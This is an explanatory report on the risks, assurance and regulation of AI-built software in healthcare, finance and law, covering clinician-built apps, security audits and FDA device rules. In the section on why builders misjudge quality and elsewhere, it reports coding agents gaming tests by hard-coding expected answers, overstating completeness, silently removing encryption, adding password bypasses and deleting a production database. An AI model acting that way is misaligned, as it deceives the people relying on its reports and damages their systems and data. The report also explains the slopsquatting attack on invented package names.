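# AI-Built Software in Healthcare, Finance and Legal Compliance: Risks, Assurance and Liability

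## What AI-built software is and what assurance means in regulated fields

AI-built software is software for which an AI model wrote most of the code, whether or not a person reviewed it. Healthcare, finance and law long relied on professional developers for their programs and designed their checks accordingly. Since 2025, tools that turn a plain-language description into a working program have let doctors, lawyers and office staff build applications themselves, often within days. Some of these programs handle patients' medicines or customers' money, and those patients and customers have no practical way to inspect the code. Assurance is the work of establishing justified confidence that software is safe and fit for its purpose. Traditionally, most of that work happens before release.

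Whether AI wrote a product's code is separate from whether the product runs an AI model. A date calculator written entirely by an AI model may contain only arithmetic, so it gives the same answer to the same input every time. A chatbot that interviews patients runs an AI model, and its answers can vary even if a careful engineer wrote all the surrounding code.

### From a request to a running application

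A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs, tests and changes code over many steps with little human input. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code, released in February 2025, and OpenAI's Codex, which followed shortly afterwards, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can also open files, run commands on a computer and change what it finds there, as Johnston, Holtz and colleagues explain in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex users.

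Suppose a nurse asks an AI agent for a web page that schedules home visits. The agent drafts a plan and creates the files. Then it starts the program, reads any error messages, edits the code and tries again, perhaps dozens of times, until the program runs and its tests pass. Finally, it sets up a database and a server so that colleagues can open the page at a web address. The nurse now has a working page but may never have seen its code.

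*Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026), a review by a group of early adopters, also describes simpler routes. Users can ask a chatbot for blocks of code and paste them into an editor, but this is fiddly because they have to run the code and copy every error message back by hand. Platforms such as Lovable and Replit put the conversation, code editor and running application in one browser window, and the group thinks these suit beginners best. On any route, they advise starting with the smallest useful version, trying odd inputs on it, and saving the prompts and a copy of the code before asking for the next feature.

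Vibe coding is building software by describing it to an AI and using the result without reading the code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced the term in February 2025 (Healthy Debate, 2025), and people have since used it loosely. Ong and colleagues use it for everything from complete reliance on the model to careful collaboration. The narrow sense is more useful for assurance because it indicates whether anyone has understood the program. In AI-assisted programming, an engineer may use the same agent but reads each change before accepting it and takes responsibility for the result. Nobody can tell from the finished product which method was used.

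Development records often don't settle this either. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents started over 40% of the pull requests on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, in September 2026, up from 17% in March. A pull request is a proposed change that waits for someone to accept it. The figure is a share of proposals and does not measure how closely anyone read them.

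### What regulated fields ask for before release

Before releasing software, the maker traditionally writes down what it must do (the requirements), then works out what could go wrong and how badly it could hurt someone (the hazard analysis). Someone other than the programmer tests the product. The maker keeps records of all this, and a named person or company takes responsibility for the product, including repairs after release. The details differ by field. A device maker answers to a medical regulator, a bank to supervisors who look at how it controls its systems as a whole, and a lawyer to the court and the profession for the work itself, whatever tool produced it.

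These demands have practical reasons. Unlike wear in a mechanical part, a software fault is present in every copy and affects every user who meets the same conditions. Testers can try only a small share of the possible inputs, so they need the hazard analysis to decide which ones to try. Independent testers are needed because a programmer who misreads a requirement will usually repeat the mistake in the tests, and an agent that writes both the code and the tests may do the same. Records let an investigator reconstruct a failure years later, when the people who built the product have left. Someone also has to monitor the software to notice that it has failed. Harvard Chan School's material for a course on building AI tools for healthcare, whose stated aim is "leaders who won't be fooled by a demo", stresses who monitors a tool and what happens when it fails.

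Pearl, a physician who writes about healthcare, suggests that doctors could vibe-code an app into which patients type two or three home blood-pressure readings a day. One of the doctor's instructions would be that the app advise patients to contact the office if their readings exceed a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 160 for the upper number, and a patient enters 130, 135 and 185, which average 150. The app would give this patient the advice if the coding agent took "readings" to mean any single reading, but not if it took the word to mean the day's average. Pearl's wording allows either meaning, and an agent may well pick one without asking.

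Verification checks that software meets its written requirements. Suppose the requirement specifies an average. A tester enters the three readings, sees no warning and correctly marks the test as passed. Validation checks that the requirements, and so the software, meet the users' real needs. A cardiologist sees the same result and objects that a reading of 185 should have prompted a call. In this case, the code correctly implements a requirement that is wrong. Validation would also cover whether patients measure their blood pressure properly at home and whether they call the office when the app tells them to.

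Traceability means recorded links from each hazard and requirement to the code and the test that deal with it. For a corrected version of the app, part of the record might look like this:

| Hazard | Requirement | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average hides one dangerous reading | Warn if any single upper reading is above 160 | Warning rule | Enter 130, 135 and 185; expect a warning |
| A typing slip creates a false reading | Ask the patient to confirm any upper reading above 250 | Entry form | Enter 1350; expect a request to confirm |

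Such a table is useful when the software changes. If the doctor later asks an agent to redesign the entry form, the team can see at once which hazard to reconsider and which test to rerun.

A quality system is an organisation's documented procedures for designing, checking, releasing and correcting its products. For this app, it would set out who may change the threshold, who approves a new version, where a patient's complaint goes and how the practice would warn users about a fault. An agent can draft these procedures in minutes, but people have to follow them.

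The full route is slow. *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026) describes a company whose system will adjust heart-failure medicines using more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria. For each recommendation, the system records the logic, the evidence and a hazard class under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The company plans a study in shadow mode, in which the software runs alongside real care without influencing it, and aims to submit the product to the US Food and Drug Administration within 24 months. Two years may be reasonable here because a wrong dose of these drugs can put a patient in the emergency department, but it would be far too long for a date calculator.

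### Three clinicians who built their own tools

Michał Nedoszytko, a cardiologist then working in Belgium, built PostVisit.ai in seven days in February 2026 for an Anthropic competition. About 13,000 people applied, 500 were accepted, and he came third. According to Healthcare Brew's *Q&A with Abridge's new clinician scientist*, the app transcribes the appointment, draws on the patient's health record and then answers the patient's questions at home.

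He told ReachMD, a broadcaster for physicians, that he spent two or three hours discussing the design with Claude Code until he had a long requirements document, then told the agent to start. He expected to wait a day or two, but the first version was ready in forty minutes. It had errors, and he spent a few more days polishing it. He dislikes the term "vibe coding" because to him it means ignoring how the program works. He wrote the requirements first so that he could check each step against them.

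Nedoszytko had worked in computing for more than 20 years and had already built medical record systems, according to ICT&health's *Doctors can now turn ideas into working AI tools in days* (2026). His case is therefore better evidence of what an agent adds to an experienced builder than of what a novice can do. He spent about three years of nights and shifts building an earlier record system for his specialty, and he thinks the same job would now take a few weeks.

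After seven days he had a demo that included steps towards compliance with US health privacy law, but he told ReachMD that "it is not a production-ready program" and that making it one would take privacy, data security, compliance and legal work. Loading Dose AI's *The demo works. That's the easy part* (2026), a newsletter for clinicians, reports that a cardiologist who built a patient app in a week, evidently Nedoszytko, has since written in the journal *NEJM AI* about everything the demo left out. He distinguished firmly between making software and making it safe in *Abridge's Dr. Michal Nedoszytko on Physicians Who Build Software*, an episode of that journal's podcast. One reason, Nedoszytko (2026) writes in *What It Takes to Be a Clinician-Builder at Abridge*, is that clinicians train to take responsibility for clinical decisions, "not for security architecture".

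Since May 2026 he has worked for Abridge, which sells AI tools to hospitals and pairs its clinicians with engineers, so he now has an interest in that conclusion. But he told ICT&health much the same in March, before he joined. Anthropic (2026), which sells the agent, also summarises his conference talk as covering "why engineers matter more, not less".

Grant Blashki, a GP in Melbourne, is a purer example of vibe coding. In *I'm a GP who's built 10 apps*, Blashki (2025) says he had no coding background and that most of the apps took him two or three days each with Replit's agent. One helps patients make a checklist before an appointment, another sends health tips to their phones, a third compares a GP's management plan with guidelines, and a fourth helps people who know nothing about football join in weekend conversation. He admits that he does not fully understand the code and that things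 break "a lot". Errors matter far more in the app that checks management plans than in the football app, because they could affect a patient's care, and the law may treat that kind of tool as a medical device.

*Physician-Led AI Development in Primary Care* (Nassehi, 2026) describes Sokrates AI, a chatbot that took a patient's history before the appointment by asking a series of probing questions. Damoun Nassehi, a physician in Norway with no formal training in software engineering, built it almost entirely by prompting AI tools and hosted it on a server that complied with European data protection law. Nassehi used it informally in real consultations with about 20 patients over one month in autumn 2025. It helped most with written e-consultations and with patients who disclosed psychosocial concerns. Nassehi then stopped using it because it was a burden to implement and simpler alternatives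 were good enough for routine use.

That finding was about validation, and it took only a month with 20 patients. A test that small can show that a tool is not worth the trouble, but it shows very little about safety, because a fault that affects one patient in a hundred would have about an 82% chance of never appearing among 20. Nassehi is careful to present the project's clinical lessons as hypotheses for others to test.

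### What small teams gain

Commercial software leaves gaps for economic reasons. Healthy Debate notes that installing a record system can cost a large group of hospitals close to $100 million, and that changing it to suit one clinic's routine may cost extra or be impossible. Pearl writes that big academic centres employ engineers to adapt such systems, but that most physicians cannot afford to. Vendors will rarely take on a problem that affects one department and that no insurer pays anyone to solve.

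Patients who need regular injections into the eye return every 4 to 16 weeks, and at each visit the doctor has to count the weeks since the last injection. Few record systems calculate this. Ong and colleagues used AI to build a calculator with two date fields in under fifteen minutes. They estimate that it saves about 30 seconds per patient, which would come to 20 minutes in a clinic of 40. They read the code and checked the outputs before using it, so the tool is AI-built but not vibe-coded in the narrow sense.

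Their second, more ambitious example is the Cataract Calendar, which its makers prototyped on Lovable. It turns a patient's eyedrop regimen into a month-by-month schedule that a hospital can print in black and white. Studies with electronic monitors have found that patients take, on average, about half of their prescribed doses of eyedrops after surgery. The makers have gathered feedback from patients but have not yet tested whether the calendar improves adherence.

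The sums are small. *$2,800, 21 repos, 24 stars*, by evestel, reports that one builder of health-data tools spent $2,800 on 21 code projects in a first year of vibe coding, or about $133 each. The 24 "stars" (bookmarks from other GitHub users) suggest that few outsiders noticed the projects. Blashki has cancelled several subscriptions because his own versions suit him better.

Prototypes can also be useful even if they never go into service. Ong and colleagues argue that a working prototype exposes mismatches with the clinic's routine that a sketch would hide, and that it gives engineers a far clearer guide than a written request. A hospital can also drop a bad idea before spending much on it.

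These benefits seem real, but the evidence comes mostly from the builders themselves. None of these accounts measures whether patients did better, and people whose apps failed rarely write about it, though Nassehi did.

### How many people now build software this way

The best figures come from the companies that sell the agents, which mostly report numbers of users rather than applications. The Next Web reported that Codex had 5 million weekly users in June 2026, of whom 20%, or about a million, were not developers. OpenAI also announced a feature for creating and sharing hosted web applications, which removes one of the last technical steps for a beginner. OpenAI says the number of non-developers has risen 137-fold among individual users and 189-fold among users in organisations since August 2025, though multiples this large usually mean the starting number was tiny.

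Most of that million are probably not building applications. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* quotes OpenAI as saying that knowledge workers mainly use Codex for documents such as reports, spreadsheets and contracts, and increasingly for "lightweight tools that previously required engineering support". So the number of Codex users outside software engineering who build applications was below a million in June, by an unknown margin. That figure excludes users of Claude Code, Replit, Lovable and other products.

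An Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 users between October 2025 and April 2026, according to Digital Today, which reports that use is spreading into management, finance and law. On coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded at nearly the same rate as software engineers. Success meant that the person accomplished what they set out to do, with evidence such as passing tests.

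This is a company's analysis of its own product, but it fits the clinicians' accounts and is good evidence that people outside engineering can build working tools. The measure of success is close to verification, except that the result is compared with what the user had in mind instead of written requirements. A session could therefore count as a success even if the user asked for the wrong thing, like the average in the blood-pressure app, or never thought to ask for access controls on the patient database.

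## How AI-built software fails and how often

Many faults in AI-built software go unnoticed at first because the program runs and the screens look right. An application with no access controls, for example, can still do everything its builder asked for. These faults appear only when someone enters an unusual value, visits without logging in or changes the program months later.

### Missing access control

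A web application runs partly in the user's browser, which displays the screens, and partly on a server, which holds the data. On every request, the server must check who is asking and whether that person may see or change the record. A login page in the browser cannot replace this check, because anyone who finds the server's address can skip the page and request the data directly. If the agent leaves out the server's check, the builder, who always logs in properly, has no reason to notice.

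Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 live open-source web applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. They found broken access control in 64% of them, more than any other kind of flaw. In one application, the agent added a key check to a new set of routes but left 11 older routes open. In another, the login route looked up the visitor's email address and let the visitor in. The code contained a note to add password verification later, but nobody added it.

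Many such applications rely on row-level security, a database setting that limits which records each user can read. *The VIBE-HI framework* (Alqheedan and Alzughaibi, 2026), a proposal for governing clinicians' vibe coding, cites an audit of 1,645 applications from one platform. About 70% had this setting switched off, and roughly 10% leaked personal information.

In *An AI Vibe Coding Horror Story*, published in March 2026, technology blogger Tobias Brunner (2026) describes a case he encountered as a patient. Someone at a medical practice had watched a video about how easily anyone can now build software, and the practice then built its own patient management system instead of using an established product. Outsiders could both read and change its records. The ability to change records is more dangerous than the privacy risk from reading them, because a patient could end up in hospital if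 someone deleted an allergy from their record.

RedAccess, an Israeli security vendor, ran the largest search for exposed applications. It was researching employees' unauthorised use of AI for its customers, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its team searched Google and Bing for addresses on the domains where Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify host users' applications, according to PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* (2026).

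Accounts of what it found differ. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* reports 380,000 publicly accessible assets, about 5,000 of them containing sensitive corporate data. PPC Land, following a report in WIRED, describes more than 5,000 applications with essentially no authentication, close to 2,000 of which appeared to expose private data. Futurism's *Open Door Policy* puts the exposed share at 40%, while the OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, reports that all 5,000 exposed sensitive data. PPC Land's account is the most detailed, and its figures match Futurism's 40%. Most likely, then, 5,000 is the number of unprotected applications, and Axios and the OECD entry mistakenly reported it as the number exposing sensitive data.

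On that reading, about 1.3% of the public assets had almost no protection and about 0.5% appeared to leak private data. Neither figure is a failure rate, because the 380,000 assets presumably include many pages that their owners want the public to see, and the search missed applications on their owners' own domains.

Axios checked several cases itself, including an internal application with details of a health company's UK clinical trials and another with a Brazilian bank's financial information. RedAccess also described a hospital application with summaries of doctor-patient conversations. WIRED could not be certain that the data it saw were real, though RedAccess says the owners of a few dozen applications confirmed the exposure.

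The platforms mostly blamed their users' settings. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that public applications are supposed to be reachable and that users can make them private with one click. Lovable called configuration the creator's responsibility. Wix, which owns Base44, said RedAccess had given it no verified example and that anyone could easily fake an application full of realistic data. Netlify did not respond. None of the three that replied denied that the applications were open. The researchers told Axios that some tools made applications public unless the user changed the setting. The platforms' defence is weakest in those cases, because beginners who do not know about the setting have not chosen to make their applications public.

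### Insecure code patterns

Suppose an AI agent builds a clinic's application with a search box for patients' names. An unsafe version inserts whatever the user types into a database command, so a user who types a fragment of database language can make the database run it, which is called an injection attack. A safe version passes the name to the database separately from the command. Both versions work for an ordinary name such as "Smith", so ordinary use will not reveal which one the agent wrote.

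*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) traces one such failure. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, was asked to rebuild a component that imports files from an uploaded archive. It wrote 207 lines and 33 checks of its own, found and fixed a bug with corrupt archives, and passed all 14 of the researchers' hidden functional tests. It failed all four hidden security tests because it had used the default mode of a standard file reader, which carries out instructions hidden in an uploaded file. Two other models used the same reader's safe mode and passed all the tests.

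Deng and colleagues trace 55.5% of the 1,186 vulnerabilities they confirmed to rules the code needs but the user never stated. Agents also seem to differ in whether they look for such rules. *SecureVibe* (2026) reports that an agent whose solutions worked but were insecure was less than half as likely to plan and test for the hidden security requirements.

Agents can also copy vulnerabilities from a project's existing code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had agents fill each of 20 gaps in real C and C++ projects twice, changing only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was safe or unsafe. When that code was unsafe, the share of secure results fell by 25 to 49 percentage points across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%. If a clinic asks an agent to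 extend an old, flawed program, the new code may have the same flaws.

Sometimes the agent weakens security to fix something else. When the login service returned an error in one of the applications that Deng and colleagues audited, the agent added a bypass with a fixed password. For *Bad Vibes*, the campaign group Privacy International had an experienced developer build several programs with AI tools. When the developer pointed out faults in a messaging program's encryption, the agent removed the encryption without saying so, and messages still went through. The developer's health application, which stored medicines and blood pressure, worked well but lacked a salt, the random data that a program adds to each password before storing it so that thieves cannot crack the whole list at once.

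### Invented software packages

Most software relies on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A language model sometimes suggests a package that does not exist but has a plausible name. Usually the installation fails. But anyone with an email address can register a new package, so an attacker can ask models for code, collect the names they invent and publish malicious packages under those names. A builder who later accepts one of these suggestions runs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

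Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 about 40,000 programming questions each, then checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions referred to packages that did not exist. Commercial models from 2024 averaged 5.2%, with a low of 3.6%, so the lowest rate has barely changed in two years. Open models improved greatly from an average of 21.7%.

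All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker can use one package to reach users of several companies' models. The danger is still mostly potential, since people registered only about 1% of the invented names within six months, usually with no sign of malice. However, at least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it, and malware appeared under one more after the experiment.

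### Plausible but wrong domain rules

Security tools cannot find a wrong medical formula, because the code is otherwise sound. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) describes an audit that found more than 20 errors in the calculators behind a well-known test of medical arithmetic. One kidney-function formula used 0.7 for men instead of 0.9. A pneumonia score gave a point for blood urea above 19 instead of above 20, another calculator rounded too early, and a third multiplied where it should have divided. The factor for comparing fentanyl patches with other opioids was 0.13 instead of 2.4, about 18 times too low. These errors are not a measure of AI-written code in particular, but they show that a formula can be wrong by a single number, which a builder who does not read the code will not see.

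Language models make the same kinds of mistakes. In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026), the errors that remained after corrections were unit conversions the model had invented and scores one band too high or too low, while the medical knowledge was sound. A library of validated calculators gave the right answer in all 440 cases it covered. But validated code can go out of date. A preliminary check of the 55 calculators in the test flagged 16 for their version, use or coefficients, and current guidelines had replaced four of them.

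Trying out a tool may not reveal that it misreads dates. If a tool like Ong and colleagues' eye-injection calculator read 03/04/2026 as 4 March when the clinic meant 3 April, it would be 30 days out, which is longer than the shortest interval between injections. A tester who entered 25/04/2026 would miss the error, because that date has only one possible reading. An alert clinician may notice a mix-up of blood glucose units more easily, because 5.5 mmol/L, the unit used in Britain, is about 99 mg/dL, the unit used in the United States.

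*AgentMD*, a 2025 project, gives a rough idea of how often AI-built software contains errors. An AI agent built 2,164 medical calculators from published literature. They were over 85% accurate on quality checks and passed over 90% of unit tests, which check small pieces of a program. At that accuracy, up to about one calculator in seven could have a fault.

Published code may understate how common these errors are. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) counted 54 cases of an unsuitable or wrong basic method in developers' conversations with AI, but only seven in the code they had saved to their projects, probably because developers discard code they can see is wrong. Professional developers can recognise such code, while a clinician will recognise a clinical result if it is wrong enough and a lawyer will recognise a wrong filing deadline, but only in the cases they happen to try.

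### Later edits that break earlier behaviour

Any change to software after release can break something that used to work, which programmers call a regression. An agent usually reads only part of a large program before changing it, and the request rarely lists everything that must stay the same. If a doctor asks for a simpler form for entering blood-pressure readings, the agent may remove the question that catches typing errors.

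*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu et al., 2026) tested how well 20 models maintained real Python projects through up to 20 rounds of changes. Most models avoided all regressions in fewer than a quarter of the 100 tasks. Only two, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus series, did so in more than half. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company, and the study dates from March, so today's best agents would probably do better. On tasks the models solved, most followed surface conventions such as naming better than the original developers had, but all 20 did worse than the developers on a measure of maintainability.

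Untidiness in agent-written code may matter less than one would expect. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task twice, once starting from human developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work. Two-thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed an earlier test, and only 1.9% of the tasks that began from those ended with every test passing. Where the agent's earlier work passed all the tests, the disadvantage disappeared. The damage therefore came mainly from unrepaired old faults, and a team can prevent much of it by rerunning every old test after each change.

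An agent with access to a live system can also do harm without writing faulty code. Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* reports that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds.

### How often current models write insecure code

Alqheedan and Alzughaibi cite a 2021 finding that about 40% of 1,689 AI-generated programs contained known kinds of vulnerability, and a 2025 figure of 45% across more than 100 models. Both figures still circulate, but better models have since replaced the ones tested.

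Deng and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the applications they audited. They rated about two-thirds of the flaws as high or critical in severity, and two researchers confirmed each flaw by hand. The sample covers open-source projects built with Claude Code or Lovable, so it may not represent private tools in hospitals or banks. Still, these were complete applications in public use, which makes the 91% figure the most relevant one for vibe coding.

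In a controlled test in October 2026, Wu and colleagues took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one and asked six leading agents to write it again from a description that didn't mention security. The agents produced working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. The researchers chose places where a serious mistake was possible and favoured the harder cases, so the results don't show how often agents write insecure code in general.

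The differences between types of flaw matter more for regulated fields than the average. Agents did best at memory safety, where the fix is a check beside the relevant line, and produced working, secure code in 34% of those attempts. When the fix depended on a policy about which data the program may reveal, they succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts. Controlling who may see which record is what a hospital or bank most needs its software to get right, and no agent can work out those rules from the code alone.

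Asking for security in the prompt can help. In the same test, one added sentence raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's only from 18.0% to 19.1%. Deng and colleagues found a similar effect when they recreated the situations behind 70 of their vulnerabilities. The agent repeated the flaw in 25.7% of runs with a short, non-expert prompt, but in only 11.0% when the user asked for production-ready code. Using a stronger model made no difference. Detailed technical instructions raised the rate to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less judgement of its own. A long requirements document like Nedoszytko's therefore needs to cover security too. Results also varied by chance, and in 22% of cases the flaw appeared in only one or two of three identical runs.

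It is harder to say whether human developers do better. Wu and colleagues used vulnerabilities from real projects, so people had presumably made most of these mistakes first, but the test did not give people the same tasks. Deng and colleagues set their results beside industry figures in which far fewer applications have each type of flaw, but they warn that differences in scope and method rule out a direct comparison. The evidence supports the claim that agents often write insecure code when nobody asks for security, but not the claim that they write worse code than a hurried professional. For a clinician's tool, the more realistic comparison may be with a spreadsheet or no tool at all.

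### Why builders misjudge quality

Alqheedan and Alzughaibi describe two experiments in which people misjudged their own work with AI. In a 2023 study, participants who wrote security-sensitive code with an AI assistant produced more vulnerabilities than a control group, yet rated their code as more secure. In a 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but they were 19% slower with it.

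Both experiments used long-outdated tools, and the second measured speed instead of quality, so their numbers can't be assumed to apply to current agents. The misjudgement is easier to generalise, because builders still judge by what they can see, and agents have become very good at producing things that look finished. For example, Kimi-K3's file importer, with its 33 passing checks, would have reassured almost anyone.

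The agent's account of its work can make this worse. Privacy International's novice, who built a website for reviewing hiking trails, found the agent's explanations vague or full of jargon and struggled to get it to admit mistakes, even when asking directly. Another agent, used by the experienced developer, described its messaging server as a "100% complete implementation", but the server kept much of its data only in temporary memory. When asked to write tests, the agent wrote the expected answers into the code so that the tests would pass. The developer caught this by reading the code.

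*AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management* describes software that a physicist wrote with AI to track the radioactive seeds used in cancer treatment. The physicist reports that no outside engineer reviewed the code and that it had no automated tests. The physicist and the users tested it by hand, partly while it was already in clinical use. The paper warns other departments not to take its measurements of code structure as clinical validation.

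### Agents can also find the faults

The same models are good at finding flaws. Deng and colleagues used AI agents for the first pass of their audit, which took about 39 minutes of computing time per application. Two outside experts checked 20 of the applications without seeing the agents' results and found nothing the agents had missed. The agents also found 95.7% of the known flaws in a practice application used in security training. However, they raised many false alarms, and the researchers could confirm only 1,186 of the 2,125 possible vulnerabilities left after removing duplicates.

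Agents can often find flaws in their own code. When asked to look for bugs in experiments by Sun and colleagues, they identified the vulnerability they had just introduced in 69.9% of cases. The wording of the request seems to matter, since a general instruction to review the changes lowered the rate of repeated flaws only from 25.7% to 23.8% in tests by Deng and colleagues. In about a fifth of the runs that went wrong, the agent mentioned the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. A second model may help more, because different models miss different things. The six agents in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues together solved 44% of the tasks securely, compared with 25.1% for the best agent alone.

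A separate security review takes little effort and is worth doing, even for an amateur. But it will not detect a clinically wrong threshold, and someone still has to decide which warnings to act on.

Supervised agents have also successfully rewritten very large programs that already had strong test suites. These tests record the old program's behavior in detail, so they expose most regressions immediately. But a doctor's new application has no old program to compare with, and if the agent that builds it also writes the tests, they may repeat its misunderstandings.

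### The record of patient harm

Alqheedan and Alzughaibi searched the literature up to February 2026 and found no peer-reviewed report of an incident traced to a vibe-coded clinical tool. They also found none in MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of reports about medical devices. They think the main reason is that clinicians began publishing such tools only in 2025.

Reporting is probably just as important. Incident reports describe what happened to the patient and which device was involved, but they rarely record how the code was written. A tool that a doctor built for one practice may have no manufacturer to file a report and no product name to file it under. If an incorrect threshold in the tool leads to a wrong dose, the record may show only a prescribing error.

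Even if every harm were reported, estimating the risk from these tools would require knowing how many people had used them. If 3,000 patients had used them and none had been harmed, the risk per patient would be below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Nobody knows how many patients have actually used them. The absence of reported harm is good evidence against widespread, obvious injuries, but it is little help in judging whether occasional ones occur.

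Later cases have put patients' data at risk. Brunner's account appeared in March 2026, and RedAccess described the hospital application in May. In June, Deng and colleagues reported that a healthcare provider's platform exposed a large volume of customer information and had a second flaw that gave an attacker full control of its server. Exposing medical records is itself a harm, but in Brunner's case and on the provider's platform, an outsider could also have altered the information that staff relied on.

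## When a health tool counts as a medical device

A tool, including software, is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The maker may then have to register it, run a quality system and get permission before selling it. These duties don't apply to tools outside the definition, even those that work badly.

### Intended use

Intended use is the purpose a maker claims for a product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers it from labels, advertising and the maker's own statements, and sometimes from how the product reaches its users. A disclaimer such as "not medical advice" therefore doesn't determine intended use on its own. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) gives the example of an app that switches on a small light. The app is a device if its maker promotes it to doctors for examining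 patients, but not if the maker offers it for lighting up objects in general.

This test applies in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the code, and whether or not the finished product runs an AI model. An AI-built program that looks for irregular heart rhythms is therefore a device, just as a hand-written one would be. Software for staff rotas is not a device, even if an AI wrote it.

The FDA looks at each function separately, so one app can have some functions that count as medical devices and others that don't. Under the 2022 policy, recording a consultation and sending it to the patient is not a device function, but giving patients treatment recommendations based on their own data is. The status of Nedoszytko's PostVisit.ai would therefore depend on whether its answers to patients include such recommendations.

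Under the same policy, the FDA treats the person who specifies a medical app as its manufacturer if a hired developer only turns the specification into code. Companies that supply development tools or hosting are not manufacturers. The policy predates coding agents, but by the same logic Anthropic is a tool supplier, and a doctor who describes an app to Claude Code is its manufacturer, with a manufacturer's legal duties even if the doctor has never read the code.

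The FDA has said it will not enforce its device rules for some tools that may be medical devices but pose little risk. This policy, called enforcement discretion, covers simple calculations that doctors learn in medical school, such as body mass index, the Glasgow Coma Scale and a baby's due date. Ong and colleagues' calculator for the number of weeks between eye injections is at least as simple as a due-date calculator, so the FDA is unlikely to enforce the rules for it.

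### The four US criteria for decision support

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. In 2016 Congress removed some of it from the device definition by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A software function must meet all four of the section's criteria to be excluded. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them, but such guidance does not bind anyone.

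To meet Criterion 1, software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a sensor. A tool that analyses a scan is therefore a device, while one that works from the radiologist's written report may not be. A blood-pressure reading from a clinic visit is acceptable, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between single readings and patterns, and in one of its examples just five successive heartbeat intervals from a portable monitor count as a pattern.

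Under Criterion 2, the software must display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, test results, clinical studies or guidelines. "Well-understood and accepted sources" must support the information's relevance to the patient's care. A genetic variant with no established link to the recommendation would not qualify.

Criterion 3 requires the software to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional. The FDA accepts a list of options, including a ranked list, but not a specific diagnosis or instruction. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers is a device, although the FDA doesn't enforce its rules against some low-risk types. The blood-pressure app that Pearl suggested could therefore be regulated as a device. The FDA doesn't enforce its rules against apps that let patients log and share their readings, but it does oversee software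 that checks glucose monitor readings and alerts the user when one is out of range. Pearl's app would advise patients to call when a reading exceeds 160, which looks more like the glucose alert.

Criterion 4 requires software to let clinicians independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The FDA recommends that makers describe the intended users, the inputs, the logic and any validation results in plain language, and that the software point out missing data. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because nobody has time to check it, and people under time pressure are more inclined to follow a machine's suggestion. This is one reason a sepsis alarm is a device. One of the FDA's examples, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails only this criterion. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases but doesn't tell clinicians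 which facts in the patient's record it considers.

This is the only criterion where vibe coding could indirectly matter. An AI-built calculator with a fixed formula is much easier to explain than a product that runs an AI model. But builders who haven't read the code can describe only the logic they asked for. If the agent interpreted the request differently, as it could with Pearl's blood-pressure threshold, colleagues would be reviewing logic that the tool doesn't use.

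Blashki's app for comparing a GP's plan with guidelines would probably meet all four criteria if he offered it to American doctors. The FDA's list of software that falls outside the definition of a medical device includes tools that match a patient's diagnosis to current treatment guidelines. His app would have to show which guideline it used and how the patient's details matched it.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

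On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on decision support and its 2019 guidance on wellness products. The decision-support guidance now in force is dated 29 January and makes only a minor correction to the 6 January text. Critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it added conditions not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

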